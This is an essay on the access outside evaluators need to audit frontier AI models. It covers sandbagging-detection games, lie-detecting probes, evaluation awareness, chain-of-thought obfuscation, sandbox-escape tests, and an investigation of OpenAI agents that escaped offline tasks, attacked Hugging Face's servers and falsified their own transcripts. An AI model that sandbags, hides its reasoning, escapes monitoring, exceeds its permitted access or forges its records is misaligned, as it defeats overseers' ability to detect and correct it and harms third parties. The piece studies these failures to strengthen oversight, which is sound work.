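A red team of three or four people prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the input contained a secret password. One, Cedar, did badly on many kinds of test by imitating a much smaller model, including the probabilities that the smaller model gave each possible next word. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking challenges, and its password was a tool description indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The red team did not train the remaining three to underperform,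 but it gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and padded the third to make it look larger.

A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging. It had a weak but trustworthy model for comparison and didn't know how the red team had trained the others. For the first 160 person-hours it could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but it could not train the models.

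It got one model out of five right. The blue team declared itself confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger, and suspected all three honest models. The methods that used outputs alone failed for different reasons:

- **Reading transcripts** turned up nothing suspicious in Cedar, because its mistakes looked like those of the weaker model it imitated. The honest models' odd habits, meanwhile, looked like signs of guilt.
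- **Changing the prompt** improved some honest models more than it improved Cedar. Even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised scores, so an improvement proved little.
- **Trying to make the models confess** didn't work either. The sandbaggers were no more likely than the honest models to give themselves away.

Probes, which read a model's activations, did better and detected deception in Cedar. They also gave false alarms over double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

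The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a test question, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The time limit hid Oak's hacking ability, because the team ran out of time before it could try the same method on Oak's hacking tests. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have been enough to expose the sandbagging.

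Training also improved some honest models, by ten points in one case, and the blue team got only two of its five verdicts right. Training is therefore better at bringing out an ability than at proving that the model had hidden it. This is mostly enough for an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, because a developer needs to know if its model can help make a weapon after seeing one worked example, whether or not the model was holding back.

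The method needs an example from the right kind of task. Neither training Oak on other subjects nor training it to stop refusing raised its hacking score. Someone must therefore be able to show the model a correct solution, which may be impossible for open-ended research and hazardous for work on pathogens. Models with artificial passwords may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Such a model might perform well during training and hold back elsewhere.

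In other respects the game was probably too hard on the evaluators. The red team built the habit of sandbagging directly into the models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, whereas a current model might well reveal it in its chain of thought. In a practice game with cruder sandbaggers, the blue team caught one of the two from transcripts and accused none of the honest models. The study had only one blue team and ten models across both games, too few to estimate how often any method would work. But it does show that a well-hidden ability can go undetected through 160 hours of competent testing and then appear after one training example.

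Companies have some reason to hesitate to give evaluators training access. Charnock and colleagues warn that it can give them security-critical information about harmful abilities and ways around safeguards. But evaluators can use training access without having the model's weights. The company can run the training on an example the evaluator supplies and return only the new scores, which reveals far less than sharing the model itself.

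The chain of thought also helps evaluators judge how far to trust a good result. In tests that OpenAI describes, Apollo Research indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or cause its developers to remove the ability being tested. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison cases. An evaluator without access to the reasoning would have seen the high scores but not these signs.

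Later models seem to act fairly often on suspicions that they are being tested. In 43% of its audit transcripts, by Anthropic's measure, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether to adjust the scores up, down or not at all.

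### Which limits does OpenAI accept?

In guidance published on May 29, 2026, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to begin by saying what they want to show. To find the most a model can do, they should use the strongest realistic harness and budget. To compare models, they should keep the conditions the same for all of them, and to test safeguards, they should attack as a capable adversary would. Evaluators should then report how they checked for refusals, sandbagging, faulty tasks and undeserved successes.

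OpenAI takes a demanding position on tools and budgets. It calls an avoidable failure to draw out a model's ability "a measurement failure", and wants evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if performance is still improving when they stop. It advises them on how to get the most from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex. It also wants reports to state how many results were spoiled by refusals, although disclosing refusals is less useful than preventing them.

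OpenAI shares reasoning traces more selectively, providing them "where they are needed" to assess deception, sandbagging or evaluation awareness. These are the most worrying cases, but evaluators may also be unable to interpret an ordinary failed hacking attempt without the trace. OpenAI also doesn't specify in its guidance who decides when traces are needed.

The guidance sets no minimum number of days, and it doesn't mention letting evaluators train the model or examine its weights. OpenAI also doesn't promise them the version it will release, though it does ask that reports identify the system tested, so readers can at least spot a mismatch. OpenAI therefore rejects the limits that evaluators can mostly fix themselves but allows several that only it can lift. This is hard to defend by OpenAI's own standard. If a weak harness counts as a measurement failure because it hides what a model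 can do, so does a refusal to run one training example that would have brought the ability out.

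## Which limits can hide deception?

Evaluators can confirm that a model is able to break into a network by watching it do so, but deception is harder to establish because a lie can match an honest answer word for word. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked two models whether they had a particular hidden goal, and both denied it. Only one had been trained to have that goal, so its denial was a lie. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and nobody could have identified the liar by reading them. A probe that read the models' activations caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

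### Lies that leave no trace in the transcript

Some lies contradict the rest of the transcript. If an agent's log shows three failed tests and the agent tells its user that every test passed, a careful reader can catch the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues at the safety group FAR.AI call this a contextual falsehood. They call a lie introspective when nothing in the transcript contradicts it, so the evaluator has to know what the model believes to detect it.

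One way to find out what a model believes is to ask it without any pressure to lie. In one test, researchers kept only the exam questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie.

The chain of thought or the activations may also expose a lie. Information about the model's training can reveal why it would lie, for example because it earned higher scores for recommending one supplier.

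Even an evaluator who can read a model's activations can miss deception by testing under the wrong conditions. The FAR.AI researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards renting chips from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny having this goal. With users of the free version, the model behaved normally. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal while it is talking to free users. An evaluator with full white-box access but only the free version's set-up would probably have found nothing. They would also have needed to know that the company set the model up differently for business customers.

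### How much access does a lie detector need?

The case for looking inside models predates most of today's arrangements. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) listed what each kind of access makes possible, at a time when publicly known voluntary audits relied mainly on black-box access. For instance, auditors need a model's internals to study its mechanisms or train it further, and they need documents and data to trace a fault to a decision the developer made. The paper gave evaluators a vocabulary for describing access and a good argument for more of it, but it reviewed existing techniques and didn't measure how much more an auditor would find with each extra level of access.

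In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested whether an auditor can make up for having less of one resource by using more of another. For three tasks, they trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the model, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and compute (the size of the auditing network). They ran each combination 64 times and looked for different combinations that did equally well.

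The access scale starts with the model's output and then adds its raw scores or word probabilities. Each later step adds one hidden layer, a stage of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much does a classifier favour one group over another on average? | Has the developer swapped in an answer that the model gave to some other query? | Is the reply a lie? |
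| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Compute (parameters in the auditing network) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access, mainly to the first hidden layer opened |

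Access hardly mattered for fairness. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can calculate after seeing enough outputs.

In the manipulation task, the developer deceives the auditor. For example, a bank's model might reject a loan applicant, and the bank might instead report the "approve" that the model gave to a very similar applicant. The false answer looks plausible because the model could have given it. The researchers scored the auditors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Auditors who saw only predictions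 stayed at about 0.50, however much data or compute they had.

Access improved this score. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle one added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details of the applicant that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but mostly when the auditor could also see inside the model. If the same pattern holds for larger systems, a black-box evaluator who suspects that a company is substituting answers can't find out by sending more questions.

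For lies, the researchers used transcripts in which a system prompt told a language model either to be truthful or to deceive. The auditor saw the user's question and the reply, but not that instruction. It then had to separate lies from honest replies about simple factual statements. Average AUROC scores were:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
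| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one of a model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with no hidden layers and thirty times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, and an auditing network 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The need for access also varied by model. Using only the reply text, auditors scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, which was the only model where more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers.

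These numbers may exaggerate the value of access, because the researchers gave the auditors the text as a compressed count of word fragments, which is enough to pick up patterns but not to understand a sentence. A competent human or a large language model could often identify a simple factual claim as false, and so catch the lie without seeing any activations.

The auditors also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. These included a model denying that it knew something when a user stated a harmful purpose, and a model choosing a wrong answer under similar pressure. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For wrong answers given under pressure, auditors of Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Extra training data tended to make this slightly worse once the auditor could see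 hidden layers, probably because it had learned the signs of one situation, such as a model following an instruction to lie.

The score of 0.67 is more relevant to frontier models than the 0.98, because an evaluator of a new model is looking for lies that nobody has collected or labelled, and that the model wasn't told to tell in a system prompt. Frontier models are also much larger than the ones in this study and work through long tasks instead of answering one question, so the exact scores probably won't carry over. The finding that a single layer can provide most of the benefit of white-box access seems more likely to carry over, and it would let companies offer something useful without opening the whole model. It would be worth testing on a frontier model before anyone writes it into a standard.

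### Can better probes close the gap?

Probes have a mixed record compared with monitors that read text. *Benchmarking deception probes via black-to-white performance boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) compared monitors that could see a probe's readings with monitors that couldn't. The probes helped only weakly, as Goyal and colleagues note. This comparison is more useful than a probe's score alone, because a probe that scores 0.95 adds little if a reader of the transcript would score 0.94.

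Early probes trained on simple examples also partly react to conversations that are merely about deception, even though they can score between 0.96 and 0.999, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that one such probe scored 0.374 on a set of lies about known facts. That is worse than guessing, so the probe tended to rate honest answers as more suspicious than lies.

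Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results by training probes on a far wider range of lies. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, split evenly between honest replies and contextual falsehoods. They tested the probes on agents with a hidden side task, such as a coding agent secretly instructed to do something its user never asked for. On one set of these tasks, the best probe scored 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

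That small gain is in AUROC, which averages performance over every possible alarm setting, including ones that would produce more false alarms than a security team could handle. When the researchers allowed each detector to flag 1% of innocent steps, their best probe on the large model Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than the text monitor did. It was also far cheaper to run. However, the text monitors could not read the agents' chain of thought, so the result doesn't show that probes beat a monitor with access to the full reasoning. The monitors based on the leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, did badly because their providers blocked many of the requests.

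The probes also detected introspective lies fairly well. Across eight models with hidden goals, they scored above 0.90 on five, just over 0.80 on two and 0.63 on the last. The researchers suspect that this last model did not "believe" in its goal under the test conditions. The fall to 0.67 in the other study therefore seems more likely to come from training on one kind of lie than from a limit on what activations contain.

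A much simpler method did about as well on the hidden goals as the researchers' new probe, a small network that reads several layers at once. Its median score was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", since a model may say "yes" while giving "no" an unusually high probability. This requires only grey-box access to word probabilities, which companies could still share even if they refuse to share activations. However, a model that had learned to lie thoroughly might also learn to give "no" a low probability.

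Evaluators can't treat any of these alarms as proof. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie and a probe catches 94% of lies with a 2% false-alarm rate, as in the Bird Labs test. In a million replies, it would flag 940 lies and about 20,000 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 22 would be real. To tell which ones are real, evaluators need the reasoning, the logs or a way to repeat the conversation.

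### Weights or training data?

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether people could find a model's secret goal. They trained a model to give whatever answers it believed would score highly with reward models, the automatic graders used in training, even when the graders' preferences were mistaken. They also trained it not to reveal this goal. Four teams who didn't know the goal had up to three days to investigate.

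Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. Because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, we can't tell from the game which of them made the difference, though people often cite the result as evidence for white-box access.

The training data was also unusually revealing. The researchers had written documents describing flaws in reward models to teach the model about them, and a team searching the data could come across these documents. A company's real training data is far larger and unlikely to describe whatever is hidden in its model. The game is therefore good evidence for letting evaluators search training data, but it probably overstates how quickly they would find something.

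A later study suggests that information about training mattered more than the weights. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They gave an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, different sets of tools and let it make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

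The best tools did not use the model's internals. One had the model continue raw text outside any conversation, with a second AI supplying varied openings, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and reached 53.2%. This second tool worked very well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which pointed the investigator to the favouritism. In effect, these tools recover fragments of the model's training data. They count as black-box methods, but a public chat service may not allow them, so evaluators may have to ask for them in the agreement.

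White-box tools did worse. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most thoroughly against confessing. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to confess to faults they didn't have and sent the investigator after false leads. The investigator also failed to follow up useful clues from other tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports that audits without access to model internals succeeded more often on models that put their bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. Black-box methods are therefore likely to do worst on models that don't mention their bias.

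Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable investigator might use the tools better. The behaviours also came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. In the sandbagging game, black-box methods failed and training the model further worked best, so which limits can hide deception depends on what the model is hiding. A cleaner version of the 2025 game would give one team only the weights and another only the training data.

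### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can spoil a test even when the evaluator has chosen good questions. A model whose training data includes text about AI testing may notice that a company's emails look invented or that an opportunity to cheat is suspiciously convenient. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, the evaluator records the better behaviour.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published in May with the auditing group AVERI, describes direct evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested can change its behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it acted covertly. Removing passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the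 rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't run this experiment, because it requires editing what the model has already written.

Full reasoning traces show only the suspicions of being tested that a model writes down. Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that turns activations into words. It found unspoken awareness of being evaluated in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned such awareness in 0.8%. An evaluator relying on the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases. Using a natural language autoencoder, a newer way to turn activations into words, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time in tests where the model never mentioned it.

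Those percentages are less certain than they look because no one can directly check whether a model "suspects" something. A tool that describes activations might react to the topic of testing rather than to suspicion itself, just as early lie detectors reacted to the topic of deception. The o3 experiment is more convincing because it changed the model's suspicion and measured what the model did.

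In experiments of that kind on activations, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some increase in certain forms of misaligned behaviour. Apollo asks companies to give outside evaluators an interface that lets them reduce evaluation awareness in the same way. It also wants them to provide the raw chain of thought, versions with fewer safeguards, training access and intermediate activations. More generally, Apollo wants outsiders to get an equivalent of any access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

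Apollo sells evaluations, so it gains from deeper access, and its claim that evaluators must assume awareness "is always present" goes further than the measured rates. But the request for equal access is hard to refuse. Anthropic's results show that the model's good behaviour in its tests depended partly on the model's suspicion that it was being tested, so an outsider who can't suppress that suspicion is running a weaker test than Anthropic did. Anthropic can let outsiders suppress it without handing over the weights.

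### Can evaluators trust the chain of thought?

A model's written reasoning is often the best available evidence of deception, because a model that plans to fake a test result may say so plainly there. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that a monitor reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs. Even GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, could monitor o3-mini.

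The second half of the paper's title refers to what can happen when developers use this evidence in training. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model can learn to stop cheating, or it can learn to keep cheating without writing about it. The finished transcripts may look the same either way.

In October 2026, Google reported that a training penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally affected a model's written reasoning too. Google estimated the effect using a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the course of that run, words associated with these shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's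 Shortform*, 2026).

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number rose to 1,260, in line with the signs of shortcuts in its solutions. It would have mentioned 888 and hidden 112 at the start, but mentioned 801 and hidden 459 by the end. An evaluator who counted only the admitted shortcuts would report a 10% improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and hiding four times as many.

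In a comparable run where the penalty could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although a small run can't show how large the effect was in Gemini 4 Argon itself. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite similar accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

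Evaluators who receive full reasoning traces therefore also need to know whether training ever rewarded or punished what the model wrote in them. A company can answer that question without revealing much about its methods, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the answer. A "no" may be wrong, because this has happened by accident and the company might not have noticed. Evaluators would learn more if the company told them which graders could see the reasoning and how it checked.

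Some models can also control their reasoning when someone asks them to. Cheng says Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, but nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet. An evaluator reading the model's reasoning at the time would have had little reason to doubt it.

A separate argument for trusting the chain of thought applies to hard problems. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word, so a long series of steps has to pass through what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that a model would therefore need to think out loud to do anything as difficult as a sophisticated cyberattack. On this view, a model could not hide a complicated plan, though it might hide a small lie.

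The difficulty at which this protection begins to apply is changing quickly. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. If the result carries over from mathematics to planning, a plan that takes a person half an hour to work out might no longer appear in the model's written reasoning.

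AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though doing so over tens of thousands of words was still difficult. Because the instructions were explicit, the test measures how well the models can omit content, not how often they do it unprompted.

In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.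 Still, the result shows what evaluators could miss if a company gives them action logs but withholds the reasoning.

AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. This matters when evaluators negotiate access, because an agreement to share the full chain of thought becomes less useful as models learn to do more without writing it down, even if the company fully complies. Agreements that also cover activations, or at least word probabilities, would lose their value more slowly.

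## What can be learned only from records, staff and internal systems?

An evaluator can learn whether a company's graders read a model's reasoning during training only from the training records or the people who set up the training run. Tests show only what a model does under the tester's conditions, so they can't settle that question, and they are little help in finding out what an AI agent did during a past incident, how the company uses its models internally, or whether its safeguards run the way its documents describe.

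### What happened at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into software through a specific flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but many got onto the internet, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

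Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the attack, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether ExploitGym had contributed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chain of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

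The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that before the investigation, people believed only one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

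The investigators also worked out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Many ExploitGym tasks are accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks had found a way to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got those answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. The investigators searched every transcript for agents that considered alerting a human and found at most six, but none of them did.

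Running the models on ExploitGym again could not have established these facts. It might show that the models would still attack another company, but it would not show what they did in July.

### The transcripts OpenAI chose first

For most of the investigation, the team had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected them by searching for known signs of the break-in, and the investigators didn't know how much this search had missed.

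They found out by comparing the transcripts with the message board. They picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those 15 to the agents that had written them. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time OpenAI had used a simple search to find agents that had used the board. The team took another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a likely agent. The team estimates that it ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

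On this last visit they also found that agents had tampered with their own transcripts. In at least 96 of them, the record of a command or its result was false. For example, an agent appeared to run one command while the computer ran another. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The cases they found were small and obvious experiments, but the agents had been developing the technique to fool the scorer.

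OpenAI doesn't seem to have been hiding anything with its first selection. A search for known signs of a break-in tends to return what the company already knows about. The investigators could spot the problem because they had a second set of records to check the first against, which an evaluator who receives only selected documents doesn't have.

### What the investigators could not establish

| Open question | What prevented an answer |
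|---|---|
| Would the main model do this again, or do something worse? | The team could not query the model. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The question was also outside the agreed scope. |
| How did training produce this behaviour? | The scope. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model. |
| Was the attack part of a wider pattern? | The scope |
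| How did agents break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13? | The dates. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13. |
| Were OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes adequate? | The scope |
| Did the team's AI assistants misread or misreport the transcripts? | The time available and the amount of material |
| Did any agent tamper with its transcript more subtly? | The tampering itself, along with gaps in the records |

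The agreed scope caused most of these gaps. Better access to the main model would have helped with the first question, but a company has good reason to block access to a model that has just attacked another company. The company could still let investigators run the model in a sealed environment, which would be safer than learning nothing more about it.

Because time was short and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, read most of them. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code with an innocent description. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. With more time, they could have checked more of its work,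 though no human team could have read everything.

OpenAI's right to redact affected readers more than investigators. The team's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim in the public version.

OpenAI supplied some of the missing information in its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day. According to OpenAI, agents first left messages for one another during a training run on May 12. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant it was. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The security company CrowdStrike and other advisers helped OpenAI check its understanding. But Wijk and colleagues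 did not see OpenAI's report before publication or verify it, so their independent account covers only the middle of these events.

Outsiders soon found another part of it. The Next Web reported that two people searching the open web in late August had found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. They traced the edits to OpenAI agents that had used the site as a message board in May. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had not disclosed it. The two researchers could find the edits without access to OpenAI only because the agents had left their messages on a public website.

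According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that in a full investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR's team interviewed staff and eventually got nearly complete transcripts. It could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and it could not search the training data.

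A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. Wijk and colleagues were more appreciative of OpenAI, which had invited them in while its own inquiry was still under way. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who didn't need an invitation would not face that trade-off.

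### What did sixteen employees say?

Private records can also show how weak the evidence behind a public claim is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the tests to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

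For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the questions from its employee survey and details of how it had followed up. METR found that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The survey's title named the danger level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have encouraged employees to underrate the model.

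Five employees had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify, but didn't ask the people whose answers were reassuring. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

Readers of the model's system card already knew about the five follow-ups, but couldn't have known about the missing answer or that "unlikely" covered everything up to 50%. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

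Some of the private evidence favoured Anthropic, including data on how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied heavily on its own tests and on the model having been public for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Evaluators of an unreleased model would have no record of public use to rely on, so a weak survey would matter much more.

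Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it allowed publication and redacted nothing. METR published one version that addressed the report as it stood and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR recommends the first, which keeps the criticism of the miscounted answer.

### The four-company pilot

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR investigated whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models as of February and March 2026, including the raw chain of thought. Each also provided private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing.

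According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), companies told METR about incidents they had not made public, and a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be fooled. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down.

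METR could test the models itself, but it had to trust the companies about much of the models' training. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. This matters because METR's confidence in monitoring depended on the reasoning being a fair record of what the models were doing. Even if the statement was true, it would not rule out an accident like the one Google reported in October. METR had better evidence that the models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, because it had information about their design and tested them with the reasoning turned off.

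Companies could also influence what readers learned. METR let any participant leave silently before approving the release of its private information, so readers can't know whether another company joined and dropped out. Participants could also anonymise facts about themselves. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A customer therefore couldn't use the report to tell which company had the weakest monitoring.

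METR acknowledges that it did not design these pilot terms to provide strong accountability. They may have been needed to get four competitors to take part, but they make the report better evidence about the industry than about any one company.

### Who may talk to evaluators?

Employees can tell evaluators about things nobody thought to put in the agreement. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, although the earlier incidents were outside the investigation's scope.

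Evaluators can also ask whether employees have already raised concerns. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. But a company can only report the complaints it knows about, so evaluators would learn more by also asking employees in private.

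For the May 2026 review, by contrast, a small METR team discussed the private documents with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. A shared channel is an efficient way to clear up technical points, but an engineer might hesitate to mention there that a safeguard had been off for a week, for example, because colleagues could presumably read the message.

If a company chooses which staff evaluators meet, it may put forward the best-informed person or the one least likely to embarrass it, and the evaluators can't easily tell which. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies provide an organisation chart and a list of key staff in even the lightest audit. Evaluators could then ask for particular people and notice if the company refused.

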